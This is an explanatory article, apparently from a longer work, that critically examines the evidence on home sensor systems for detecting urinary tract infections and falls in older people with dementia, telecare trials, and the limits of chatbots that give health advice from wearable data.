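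Urinary tract infections are difficult to diagnose. Diagnosis from symptoms alone is wrong about a third of the time, and a laboratory culture, which grows any bacteria in the urine, takes 24–48 hours, as Fan, Capstick and colleagues (2025) note in *Urinary Tract Infection Detection in Digital Remote Monitoring*. Quick dipstick tests give many false positives in older people. Collecting a sample from someone who is incontinent or confused can also be hard, and usually nobody tries until they suspect an infection.

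### The Minder study

Minder is a home monitoring platform from the UK Dementia Research Institute's care technology centre at Imperial College London. In an early analysis of its data, Bijlani (2022), in *An Unsupervised Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach for Adverse Health Conditions*, used motion detectors in 15 homes to look for days that did not fit a household's usual pattern. The software did not need examples of infections to learn from. It caught 84% of UTIs and hospital admissions while raising alerts on about 5% of days. Bathroom activity between midnight and 6 a.m. was the most important sign of a UTI.

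Capstick and colleagues trained software to flag urinary tract infections, using confirmed cases. They monitored 117 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment for a total of 27,828 days. Motion detectors recorded activity in each room, and a mat under the mattress recorded heart rate, breathing and waking at night. Participants did not have to wear or press anything.

Clinicians confirmed 81 infections using 258 urine samples from 64 of the participants. The researchers assumed that each result also held for the three days before and after the sample, which gave 1,752 labelled days, 534 of them infected. These days add less information than the same number of independently tested days would, because seven days from one infection are largely the same event. Some of the labels must also be wrong, since a person may have been well three days before the sample or recovering on antibiotics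 three days after it.

The software turns the sensor data into features that match known symptoms, such as the number of bathroom visits at night and the time taken to reach the bathroom from another room. It also uses the person's number of previous UTIs. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 100%. The researchers also tried neural networks and other more complex methods, using one to seven days of data, but logistic regression on three consecutive days did best.

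Capstick and colleagues trained the model on data from before 5 October 2022 and tested it on 358 labelled days after that. Its sensitivity was 65% and its specificity 71% for people whose data was not used in training. Surprisingly, sensitivity was only 55% when the training data included earlier days from the same people. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to link certain people with infection or health, and continued to do so after their condition changed.

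The 65% sensitivity has a narrow confidence interval of 64–66%, but this only describes how much the result varied when the researchers retrained the model on resampled data, not how the model would do with different patients. Patients had an infection on about 24% of the test days, or some 87 days, which is only about a dozen infections at seven days each. Detecting one more or one fewer infection could therefore change the sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

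The model did almost as well on data from two or four days before the urine sample, with a sensitivity of 64% on both, so it may be able to detect an infection days before anyone thinks of taking a sample. But its score may also partly reflect how prone a person is to infections, because the number of previous UTIs was one of the strongest influences on the score and rarely changes from day to day.

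### Green, amber and red days

With advice from clinicians, the researchers sorted the scores into three risk bands. Scores up to 30% are green (minimal risk), scores above 80% are red (high risk) and everything between is amber. After this step, sensitivity rose to 75% and specificity to 88%.

Capstick and colleagues calculated the higher figures from red and green days only, leaving out the amber days, when the model was least certain. The increase therefore does not reflect an improvement in the model. In October and November 2022, the software classified an average of 25% of monitored days as green, 69% as amber and 6% as red, so the higher figures apply to less than a third of days.

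| | Every day gets an answer | Red and green days only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days covered | 100% | about 31% |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 75% |
| Specificity | 71% | 88% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Positive predictive value with one seven-day infection a year | 4% | 11% |

Amber is a form of abstention, and it has the same drawback as the strict radar software that gave accurate heart rates for only one hour in eight. Only about 23% of infected days turn red if they turn amber as often as other days. A week-long infection gives the software several chances to catch it, but the scores overlap because each uses three days of data.

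### What a red day means when infections are rare

In the test, 77% of red days were flagged correctly. That share would be far lower in everyday monitoring, where infections are much rarer than in the test data. Clinicians confirmed 81 infections in 27,828 days, or roughly one per person per year, although they may have missed others.

Suppose each person has one infection a year and it lasts seven days. The base rate is then 7 in 365, or 1.9%. Of every 1,000 days that the software marks red or green, about 19 fall during an infection, and the software marks 14 of these red. It also marks 118 of the other 981 days red. The positive predictive value is therefore 14 in 132, or about 11%.

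The positive predictive value may be even lower than 11%. On these assumptions, 13% of the red and green days should be red, but about 19% were in Minder's own monitoring. Either participants had infections on far more than seven days a year, or the software raises more false alarms on ordinary days than it did on the test days. If false alarms explain the whole difference, the positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

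The risk scores are also misleading because infection was much more common in the training data, at about 32% of days, than it is in daily life. Adjusting the scores to a rate of one infection a year means dividing the odds by about 24. A score of 80%, where red begins, then corresponds to a real risk of about 14%, and a score of 30%, the top of the green band, to just under 2%, which is the average risk. "Medium risk" therefore ranges from the average risk to seven times the average. The correction is rough because labelled days may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. But Capstick and colleagues also found that the model overestimates risk, and they call for more work on the balance between false alarms and missed infections before anyone deploys it.

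### Which days got a urine test

The labelled days were not a random sample, because an earlier algorithm had helped the monitoring team decide whom to check for symptoms and ask for a urine sample. Infections that changed people's movements or sleep were therefore more likely to enter the data than infections that left no trace on the sensors. This probably makes the sensitivity look too high. Specificity could look too low, because people who seemed ill enough to test but had no infection are harder to classify than people on an ordinary day.

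Of the 64 people with labelled samples, 47 lived with a partner, and the motion detectors would count the partner's bathroom trips as the participant's. The sleep mat measures only one person, and adding it improved the results considerably.

Fan and colleagues tested a small neural network on later Minder data, where it detected 80% of infected days in men but 51% in women. Most of the people in that test had also supplied training data. When the researchers tested the network on participants it had not been trained on, its average sensitivity was 27%.

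Fan and colleagues then tried grouping people by how difficult their infections were to predict, with a separate final stage of the network for each group. Sensitivity in the cross-participant check rose from 27% to 71%, but on the later data the new version detected only 43% of infected days, compared with 65% for the simpler network. They think the software put some people in the wrong group because their patterns had shifted. A service that chose the model with the best validation result would have installed the one that performed worse on the later data.

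### A system that can answer "I don't know"

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from Washington State University that labels each day "UTI", "No UTI" or "I don't know" and leaves the uncertain days to a nurse.

The researchers put motion, door, light and temperature sensors in the homes of older adults with several long-term illnesses and left them running for a year. Nurses interviewed the residents remotely each week and marked the days when they judged that a UTI had flared up. Eight residents had at least one such day. The data consist of 117 days from these eight homes, 56 with a UTI and 61 adjacent days without one.

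The system uses conformal prediction, which puts a margin of error around a model's output based on how wrong the model was in earlier cases. A logistic regression model first gives each day a probability of infection. The researchers then score the model's error on about 42 days that they kept out of training and whose infection status they knew. The target is 0.25 for an uninfected day and 0.75 for an infected day. The error score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the target, divided by a number from 1.5 to 2 that is largest when the probability is 0.5. For example, an infected day with a probability of 0.60 scores 0.15² / 1.9, or about 0.012. The software then finds the cutoff that 90% of these scores do not exceed.

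For a new day, the method builds an interval from all the probabilities whose error score would be within the cutoff. If the whole interval is at or above 0.5, the answer is "UTI", and if it is all below 0.5, the answer is "No UTI". If the interval crosses 0.5, the answer is "I don't know", unless a further calculation puts at least 90% of the probability on one side.

The system abstained on 22% of days. Its accuracy on the other days was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for a model that made a prediction every day. A cruder method, which measured how much the predictions of a set of decision trees differed, abstained on 73% of days and had an accuracy of 0.71.

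### How much the abstention achieved

The gain in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.72 is too small to mean much. Each test used about 12 days, or about nine after abstentions, so one more correct answer would have raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The researchers averaged results over 20 random splits of the data, but every split reused the same 117 days, 38 of which came from one man.

People had an infection on almost half of the days in the data, far more than in ordinary life. On the days it gave an answer, the system had a sensitivity of 78% and an accuracy of 72%, which together imply a specificity of only about 65%. For someone with one seven-day infection a year, its positive predictive value would be about 4%. It might do somewhat better in practice, because days just before or after an infection are probably harder to classify than days in a healthy month.

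Other parts of the design could make the test too easy. One of the five features records whether the person had a relevant health event, such as a UTI, in the previous three days. From the second day of an infection, the software's input can therefore include the nurse's diagnosis, which would not exist on the day a new infection starts. The random splits could also put neighbouring days from one infection in both the training and the test data. The researchers also chose the model's settings using all 117 days, including those in the test data.

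Ugwu and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for their intervals, with a target error rate of 10%. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that swapping calibration days with new days would not change the statistics. Randomly splitting a single pool of days comes close to meeting this requirement. A service does not come close if it calibrates its software in eight homes and then installs it in a ninth, or if it keeps using the software after a resident starts a new medicine or becomes more confused.

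The system was wrong more often than such a guarantee normally allows, even in the original homes. In a standard conformal classifier, "I don't know" means that both answers are still possible, so only definite answers can be wrong. A 10% error rate would therefore mean wrong answers on at most 10% of all days. This system answered on 78% of days and was wrong on 28% of those, or about 22% of all days.

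The published formula may explain this, because it centres the interval on the target for whichever answer the model favours. When the model is wrong, the interval is centred on the wrong target. The formula does not explain the abstentions, however. With the reported average width of 0.20, the interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.85 or from 0.15 to 0.35, and would never cross 0.5. The software presumably centres its intervals on the model's probability instead, in which case the published proof does not apply to it.

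The researchers also showed the outputs to 42 nurses. Most found the conformal intervals clear, trustworthy and useful. The nurses had mixed views of plain probabilities and disliked the much wider intervals from the cruder method. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the system for diagnosis if the range had been smaller, but a narrow interval can be wrong. The survey measured what nurses thought of the graphs and did not test whether the graphs led them to better decisions. Another nurse asked for data on outcomes, which the study could not provide.

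Abstention also creates work if a nurse has to review every uncertain day. With 100 residents, a 22% abstention rate would mean 22 reviews a day. Minder's amber band would mean 69, more than a team could realistically investigate.

### From an alert to a prescription

In MinderCare, the NHS service that grew out of Minder, people check alerts in two stages. A monitoring team first looks for technical faults and passes on the alerts that seem real. According to the study's entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2025), a nurse-led clinical team then decides whether to contact the person or their carer, give advice, change the care plan or involve other professionals.

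At the rate in the Minder study, a service with 100 people would get about six red alerts a day, and five of them would probably be false. A nurse could phone to check each alert. If the nurse kept 80% of the true alerts and dismissed 70% of the false ones, the chance that a remaining alert was correct would rise from 11% to about 25%, but the nurse would also dismiss one in five of the real infections flagged.

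A call to a carer takes only a few minutes, so its advice threshold is low enough for 11% to justify it. The threshold for a urine sample should be higher, because collecting one from someone with advanced dementia can be difficult and distressing. The threshold for antibiotics should be much higher still, because they can have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

The urine test is an imperfect safeguard against needless antibiotics. Many older people have bacteria in their urine that cause no illness (asymptomatic bacteriuria), and a culture cannot show whether the bacteria it finds are making the person ill. Doctors normally look for symptoms to decide this, but a person with dementia may not be able to describe any. A clinical team could then be tempted to treat the sensor alert as a symptom.

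Suppose a team orders a culture after each of 100 red alerts, 11 of them correct, and that 20% of people without an infection have harmless bacteria. Even if the culture detects every real infection, about 18 of the 29 positive results come from people who don't need treatment. If the nurse's phone call first raises the share of correct alerts to 25%, 100 cultures detect 25 real infections and 15 cases of harmless bacteria. The call therefore saves laboratory work and makes a positive culture more likely to indicate a real infection.

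Capstick and colleagues instead expect better-targeted urine tests to reduce the overuse of antibiotics. This is most plausible when a nurse or doctor already suspects an infection. If the chance of infection is 24%, as on the study's test days, a red result raises it to about 66% and a green one lowers it to about 8%. A green result would not rule out an infection in a frail person, but it could support waiting for the culture result before prescribing. The study's data also suit this use better than daily screening, because they come from people who were tested for a reason.

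Changing how doctors prescribe may be harder than improving the alerts. *Feasibility of Licensed Vocational Nurses Using a CDS App* notes that staff in US nursing homes assess UTIs poorly and that few attempts to change prescribing have worked. A faster test would shorten the wait for results. Tran, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia Care Research and Psychosocial Factors*, describe a bedside device that copies bacterial DNA in urine until it is detectable, but contaminants in real samples made it less accurate. A test that finds bacteria sooner would still not distinguish an infection from harmless bacteria. The same team's work on signs of inflammation in urine may be more useful for that.

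### The MinderCare evaluation

Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust announced MinderCare in August 2025. The system monitors changes in sleep, routines and night-time safety as well as signs of infection, and staff review the sensor data every day, according to Digital Health's *Imperial trials at-home monitoring service for dementia patients* (2025). The study has no results yet. *MinderCare* (Jeyasingh-Jacob, Tecilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had enrolled 132 people by September 2026, and 103 were still using the service. Most of the 29 who withdrew had died or moved into a care home. The researchers plan to close the database for analysis in early 2027, and they have funding to continue and expand the service beyond 2026.

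The first of the evaluation's two main outcomes is the accuracy of the alerts against clinical records, including the positive predictive value, the false-alert rate and the time from alert to action. This would replace the estimates above with figures from daily use. About 100 people followed for a year might have 100 infections, far more than the dozen or so in Minder's test data. But the sensitivity figure will be reliable only if staff also find infections in people who had no alert. Regular assessments and planned calls should help, and the researchers also intend to count serious missed events.

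The other main outcome is the number of days people spend alive and out of hospital over 12 months. The researchers added it to the registry in July 2026, more than a year after recruitment began. They will use health records to find similar people receiving usual care and compare the two groups as if they were in a trial. They will not assign people to the service at random, as researchers have done in trials of telecare packages. Records may not show who has an attentive relative or who was willing to have sensors installed, and either could affect how long someone stays out of hospital. The comparison also covers the whole service, so a good result could come from the nurses' regular contact with families rather than from the infection alerts.

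False reassurance is possible here too. Edith, an 83-year-old patient in Andrews's *Innovative home monitoring service aims to improve care for people with dementia*, has had falls and trouble with her breathing. She finds it "reassuring to know that the hospital team are looking out for me", especially when her son is out. But MinderCare is not an emergency service, and nobody watches the data in real time. A family that waits for the team to ring before calling a doctor could be worse off than one without sensors.

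The registry entry lists prescribing costs among the outcomes but does not mention antibiotic courses or urine tests. Antibiotics are often cheap, so a rise in needless prescriptions could easily go unnoticed in the total. The hospital study *Improving urine testing stewardship with a technology-leveraged urine testing guideline* offers a better model. It counted monthly urine test orders and tracked bloodstream infections, in case less testing was causing staff to miss serious illness. MinderCare could use its linked health records to count both, along with the antibiotic courses that followed each alert.

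## Fall detectors and telecare packages in older people's homes

A nurse has hours to decide what to do about an infection alert, and less time after a fall. The person who fell could best say whether the alarm is real, but they may be unconscious or on the floor out of reach of a phone, so the freedom to ignore advice does not protect them.

Older people who fall can be harmed by the fall itself and by the time they spend on the floor afterwards. A long lie, usually defined as an hour or more on the floor, can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia, according to *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008). A fall detector can shorten the wait for help, but it cannot prevent injuries from the fall itself.

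### How a detector recognises a fall

An ordinary alarm pendant connects the wearer to a call centre only when they press its button. Automatic pendants and watches add an accelerometer and software that looks for the pattern of a fall.

An accelerometer at rest registers 1 g, the pull of gravity. The reading drops while the body is falling and jumps on impact. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) describes an algorithm that looks for a reading below 0.65 g followed within 0.6 seconds by one above 2.8 g. It raises an alarm if the body also moves downward faster than 0.7 metres per second and is tilted by more than 60 degrees for most of the period from one to three seconds afterwards.

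Room sensors don't require the person to wear a device. *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* explains that radar detects a falling body from changes in the reflected waves. Software learns which changes look like a fall. A depth camera measures distances by sending out near-infrared light and detecting its reflections, so it also works in the dark. Its software can represent the person as a skeleton of joints and track how it moves. Thermal sensors produce a heat map too coarse to show a face.

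Most watches that detect falls let the wearer cancel a false alarm. After a suspected fall, the watch vibrates, sounds an alert and starts a countdown, then calls the emergency services or a chosen contact unless the wearer cancels. Telecare operators often make a similar check by speaking to the person through a loudspeaker before sending anyone. Both systems summon help if the person does not respond, unlike a suggestion to go for a walk, which has no effect if ignored.

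### Staged falls and real ones

Engineers have mostly tested fall detectors on healthy volunteers who fall onto mats, because real falls are rare. Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. Their study used 29, nearly all by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that causes frequent falls.

They ran 13 published algorithms on these recordings and found that, on average, the algorithms detected 57% of the falls. The algorithm described above had the best balance of errors. In its developers' tests with staged falls, it had detected every fall, with 0.6 false alarms a day. On the real recordings, it detected 83% of falls, with about five false alarms a day. Across all the algorithms, monitoring three patients for a day produced between 3 and 85 false alarms per person.

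Volunteers know they are about to fall, and they usually drop straight onto something soft. The patients fell against walls, onto beds or onto their knees, often with a weak impact and without ending up lying flat. Each condition added to an algorithm to exclude ordinary movement also excludes some of these falls.

Bagalà and colleagues also showed why specificity is a poor guide to how well a fall detector works in daily use. If software checks every minute of two days and wrongly reports a fall in 100 of those minutes, its specificity is about 96%, but the wearer gets about two false alarms an hour.

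Broadley, Klenk and colleagues found only 22 articles that had tested fall detectors in real use (*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, 2018). Researchers now share recordings of real falls. One collection, FARSEEING, contains 208 verified falls from 92 people with an average age of 76, according to *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026).

But staged tests are still common. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review from November 2026, found that researchers had tested most wearable detectors on healthy volunteers rather than people with dementia. To compare commercial products, Bioul, Pisvin and colleagues staged more than 300 falls in a mock home for *Assessing AI-Driven Care Solutions For Ageing and Disabled Individuals*. A radar detector described in *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW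 Radar* caught 13 of 14 test falls without a false alarm, but its developers have not yet tested it with older adults in real homes.

*TaFall* (2026) tested a thermal sensor whose parts cost about $18. It detected 98% of falls staged by volunteers aged 20 to 39. The researchers then ran it for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room in care facilities to count false alarms. Some had causes that a staged test would probably not include. One person's backpack blocked the heat from their torso, so the software identified their lower half as a whole body. In another case, the software identified the warm patch someone had left on a bed as a person.

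The false alarm rate in the care facilities was 0.00126% of all the samples the software classified, so the number of false alarms depends on how many samples there were. With someone always in view and one sample a second, this rate would produce about one false alarm per room per day. At the sensor's processing speed of 20 frames a second, it could produce about 22.

### Missed falls and false alarms in use

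*Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents* (Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 62 residents in Boston, with an average age of 86, who wore automatic pendants for six months. The pendants detected 17 of the 89 falls that staff recorded, even though the researchers counted any alarm within eight hours of the reported fall as a detection. Of the 128 alarms, 111 did not match a recorded fall.

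If everyone wore the pendant throughout, that is only about one false alarm per resident every three months. The pendant raised few alarms largely because it was so insensitive. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been set off by real falls that staff never knew about.

A more recent study suggests that staff miss many falls. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, put depth cameras in the rooms of seven people with Parkinson's disease or similar disorders at a Japanese care facility. Two researchers watched all the video, without knowing what the software or the staff had reported, and counted 74 falls, of which staff had recorded 21.

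After monitoring the first four residents, the developers updated the software to fix problems such as misplaced joints in the skeleton. With the remaining three residents, the new version detected 23 of 34 falls, while staff recorded 10. It raised about 55 alerts, of which about 32 were false. That is about 1.5 false alarms and 0.5 missed falls per resident per week. This is some of the best recent field evidence, because the falls were real and the researchers did not depend on anyone reporting them. But it comes from three people in small single rooms with staff nearby.

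These residents also fell more than once a week, which makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be for most people. The 110 people over 90 in Fleming and Brayne's study had 265 falls in a year, or about 2.4 each. With the same sensitivity and number of false alarms, someone who falls that often would get about 80 false alarms a year and fewer than two correct ones. About 2% of alerts would be correct, compared with 42% in the Japanese facility. People who move more steadily might set off fewer false alarms, but this would need testing.

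Wearable sensors have detected more falls than the Boston pendant but have also raised many more alarms. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes software that detected 8 of 10 real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. Its developers had trained it on staged falls that imitated the common circumstances of older people's falls, so staged falls can be useful if they copy the circumstances of real ones. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports that a wearable combined with beacons around the home had a sensitivity of 92% and 0.65 false alarms a day.

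Newer algorithms still raise more false alarms when set to detect more falls. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested five algorithms on 20-minute recordings from FARSEEING. The software had to find the fall in a continuous signal, as it would in use, whereas many earlier tests had given it a short clip cut around each fall. The best algorithm detected 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, and a more sensitive setting detected 94% with 3.4.

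| Study | Sensor | Real falls detected | Missed falls per person per month | False alarms per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitz and colleagues | Automatic pendant | 19% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Kamo and colleagues, updated software | Depth camera | 68% | 2.3 | 7 |
| *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* | Wearable and room beacons | 92% | no figure | 20 |
| *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* | Single wearable | 80% | no figure | 24–73 |
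| Bagalà and colleagues, best balance | Waist sensor | 83% | no figure | 150 |
| Aderinola and colleagues, best algorithm | Lower-back sensor | 75% | no figure | 170 |

The hourly rates assume that people wear the sensor for 16 hours a day. The table is only a rough comparison because the people and the recordings differed greatly. Aderinola and colleagues warn that their rates may not apply to ordinary life, since every recording includes a fall. Missed falls per month also depend on how often people fall, which is why the Japanese figure is much higher than the Boston one.

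Watches have similar problems. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, note that software trained on stored recordings does notably worse on live data, and that soft falls are especially hard to detect. An older person who slides slowly off a chair may be just as unable to get up as one who falls hard.

Designers can choose a detector's setting by deciding how much worse a missed fall is than a false alarm. When Aderinola and colleagues treated a missed fall as ten times worse, the best setting for their leading algorithm detected 89% of falls, with 1.7 false alarms an hour. That setting makes sense for recordings with a fall every 20 minutes. But someone who falls 2.4 times a year goes about 2,400 waking hours between falls, and at that rate would get some 4,000 false alarms for each fall. If a missed fall were only ten times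 as bad as a false alarm, that person would do better to switch the detector off.

### Alarms that nobody pressed

A button avoids most of these false alarms, but it calls for help only if someone presses it. Fleming and Brayne followed 110 participants in Cambridge for a year through weekly reports, phone calls and visits. Of the 66 who fell, 20 spent an hour or more on the floor at least once.

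In 143 of the falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. A call alarm was available in 141 of these, but the person did not use it in 113 (80%). In 38 of the 141, the person was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those they did not use the alarm.

These totals include care homes, where residents often did not use the call bell but staff usually found them within an hour. People living in ordinary housing also left the alarm unused in 28 of 36 such falls, and people in sheltered housing in 23 of 39.

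Some participants were not wearing the pendant when they fell. One had taken it off for bed, fell while undressing and lay on the floor all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard calls through the doorbell intercom. Others could not make the alarm work, including a man whose unit had failed after a power cut. A woman who fell on the pavement outside her flat did not try her alarm because she thought it would not work there.

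Others could have called for help but chose not to. One said, "I wanted to be able to get up by myself." Another was wearing the alarm but did not use it "for fear of being taken into hospital". A better button would not have changed these decisions, because they were about independence.

Of the 28 falls after which the person used an alarm, only one or two led to an hour or more on the floor. Part of this difference may arise because people who are badly hurt or confused are less able to press the button. Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long lie about eightfold, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 31).

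Fleming and Brayne suggested automatic detectors for people with cognitive impairment. An automatic pendant would help someone who is wearing it but cannot press the button. Someone who has left the pendant on the bedside table would need a sensor in the room instead. A person who does not want help can still cancel the countdown.

### When no reply should bring help

If an emergency can leave the user unable to reply, the system that detects it should not need the user's agreement to act, because a missing reply is itself evidence of an emergency.

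Suppose an operator calls through a loudspeaker after every alert. In this invented example, 60% of people who are on the floor don't answer, and neither do 10% of those who are fine, perhaps because they are in the garden or hard of hearing. Getting no answer therefore multiplies the odds of a fall by six. If 2% of alerts are correct, as in the estimate for people over 90, the probability of a fall rises from 2% to about 11% when nobody answers.

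The service can use a different advice threshold at each stage. If finding one person on the floor is worth 100 needless calls, the threshold for calling is about 1%, and every alert justifies a call. If finding them is worth only 20 needless visits by a neighbour with a key, the threshold for a visit is about 5%. The first alert does not justify a visit, but an alert followed by an unanswered call does. A service that sent the neighbour only if the person agreed would fail the people who most needed a visit, because they may be unable to answer.

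A reply to the service's call shows that the person is conscious, but not that they are off the floor. Some of the people in Cambridge spent a long time struggling to get up and would probably have told an operator that they were fine. The service should respect that answer from someone able to make the decision, but it can ask whether they are standing and call again ten minutes later. Someone with severe dementia may cancel an alert without understanding it, so a carer should decide whether to cancel it.

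Calling everyone is also expensive for the service. At the Japanese cameras' false alarm rate, 1,000 customers would generate about 220 needless calls a day. A countdown on a watch or a spoken question from a device could prevent many of these calls. False alarms also affect whether people keep using a detector.

A countdown doesn't help when the detector misses a fall, as it did 11 times out of 34 in Japan. A slower check with a different sensor could catch some of these cases. For example, if the motion detectors have registered nothing by the time someone is normally up, the service can call, and send someone if there is no answer. A person who fell at midnight would still be on the floor until morning, but perhaps not for days. The detector should not replace a daughter's evening phone call, because her call can reveal a missed fall.

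### Do telecare packages keep people at home?

The largest trial of these packages for people with dementia was ATTILA, reported in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (2021). Howard, Gathercole and colleagues randomly assigned 495 people in England, with an average age of 81, to a full or a basic package. The full package included whatever devices and response services an assessment recommended. The basic package had only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and, where suitable, a pendant alarm.

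The trial measured how soon people moved permanently into a care home. People with the full package moved at 0.84 times the rate of the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12), a result compatible with anything from a 37% lower rate to a 12% higher one. The ratio before adjustment was 0.75, but by chance the people with the full package had started out less impaired in their daily activities. The trial was designed to detect a large fall in care home entry, from 50% to 35% over two years, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

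People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower, a difference of 0.105 quality-adjusted life years over two years, equivalent to losing about 38 days of full health. The finding is uncertain because carers' ratings of the same people showed no significant difference and many participants' own ratings were missing at follow-up. It is still a reason not to assume that extra equipment is harmless. In interviews, some participants and carers said they found the technology disruptive.

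Howard and colleagues suggest that the full package may also have made people more aware of danger. Twelve people in that group moved into care because of safety concerns, compared with four in the basic group. Fewer moved because of wandering (5 compared with 13) or because they could no longer manage daily activities (14 compared with 29). These numbers are small, and the researchers examined many reasons, so any one difference could be due to chance. Similar numbers in the two groups (86 and 88) had a fall classed as a serious adverse event.

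The devices often did not match what people needed. Assessors' recommendations followed the needs assessment only loosely, and the equipment installed did not always follow the recommendations. This mismatch could explain the disappointing result, but Howard and colleagues point out that it reflects normal practice in English social care. A council that buys the same devices through the same system would probably get a similar result.

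The Whole System Demonstrator trial in Cornwall, Kent and Newham was larger, with 2,600 participants, but did not specifically recruit people with dementia. It compared newer telecare, such as automatic fall and bed sensors, with usual care. Adam Steventon, a lead researcher on the trial, wrote in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that telecare had no convincing effect on admissions to hospital or care homes, length of hospital stay, home care or contacts with GPs. The results were consistent with anything from a 13% reduction to a 3% increase in the proportion of people admitted to hospital. The analysis covered only publicly funded services over one year.

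A US trial tested remote activity monitoring, in which home sensors track a person with dementia and notify a family carer of possible problems. Joseph Gaugler and colleagues reported in 2019 that the monitoring had no significant overall effect on 132 carers after six months.

Studies in hospitals and care homes are no more encouraging. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review, found no consistent evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries, although one study found 1.6 fewer falls a month. A bed sensor might prevent a fall if a nurse arrives before the patient stands up. A detector that responds to the impact can only bring help sooner, so its main benefit should be less time on the floor. Neither English trial used time on the floor as a main outcome.

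### What the trials say about advice

Both English trials compared more equipment with less. People in the ATTILA control group could have a pendant alarm, and so could those receiving usual care in the Whole System Demonstrator, so the results do not show that alarms are useless. Howard and colleagues note that the basic devices may themselves prevent harm, leaving less for the full package to add. The difference in technology costs between the ATTILA groups was also modest, with an average of £322 per person in the full group and £214 in the basic group.

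The trials provide even less evidence about suggestions to sleep, drink or walk. Of the 888 devices installed in ATTILA's full group, 338 were for safety and 160 gave reminders or prompts. The reminders were part of a package, so their separate effect is unknown. People with dementia may also have trouble acting on a prompt that would be useful to someone else. The US trial came closer to testing advice, because the carer decided how to respond to each notification, but the notifications were about possible problems with another person.

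The trials weaken a common argument for advisory systems, that more monitoring at home must keep people independent for longer. If packages with an emergency response have not been shown to do this, a maker of gentler reminders cannot assume that reminders will. The maker would have to test the advice itself, for example by putting the same sensors and emergency alarm in every home and sending the suggestions to a randomly chosen half.

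## Chatbots that give health advice from wearable data

The designers of HeartSteps wrote its walking suggestions in advance, so they could check each one before anybody received it. A chatbot composes new advice for every question using a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers. A watch owner can ask why she slept badly, whether she is getting fitter and what to do about either. The advice depends on the watch's readings, but its wording may not show her how accurate they were.

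### What the model receives

Language models reason poorly over long series of raw numbers, so developers often use other software to summarise the data first. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), a Google paper, includes an example prompt that lists a user's age, ethnicity, weight and height, followed by averages from the wearable. The entry for deep sleep is a mean of 75.33 minutes with a standard deviation of 19.90.

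That standard deviation presumably describes how much the recorded figure varied from night to night. It does not show how far the device's measurements are from those of polysomnography, the reference method. The mean is given to a hundredth of a minute, although even the best watch in the Belgian sleep laboratory agreed only moderately with polysomnography on sleep stages. An average also does not show whether the person wore the watch on thirty nights or on twelve.

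*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks a chatbot what their biggest sleep problem is. The chatbot replies that about 12.7% of the user's sleep is deep, below a recommended 20–25%, that their readiness score of 48.9 is low, and that the two are probably related. It gives no margin of error for either number. If the readiness score uses sleep data, a single error in that data could have lowered both.

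### A watch's estimate of aerobic fitness

VO2 max, the usual measure of aerobic fitness, is the most oxygen a person can use per minute of hard exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight. The reference method is to analyse a person's breath while they exercise to exhaustion. A watch typically estimates VO2 max from heart rate and speed during outdoor walks or runs, and from details such as age and weight. A hilly route or a heavy shopping bag raises the heart rate at a given speed, so the estimate can fall even if the person's fitness has not.

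In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman's watch estimates her fitness at 27 in September and 25 in November. If her monthly estimates vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 even when her fitness is constant, the difference between two months has a standard deviation of about 2.1, and a fall of two points or more happens by chance about one time in six. If the watch's errors against the breath test have a standard deviation of 4, her true figure in November probably lies between 17 and 33. If "below average" for her age means under 26, there is still roughly a 40% chance that her true figure is above that.

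The model receives only the two estimates, her age and her step counts. It might generate a message that her fitness has fallen by 7% and is now below average, probably because she has walked less this autumn, and that two brisk walks a week would help. The arithmetic is correct, but the fall may be noise, in which case there is no change to explain. The comparison with other women is only slightly more accurate than chance.

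Two extra walks will do most people good, so nobody is likely to notice this mistake. It would matter more if she had started taking a beta blocker, a medicine that slows the heart. The watch could then overestimate her fitness, and the chatbot could congratulate her on improving while she was becoming short of breath.

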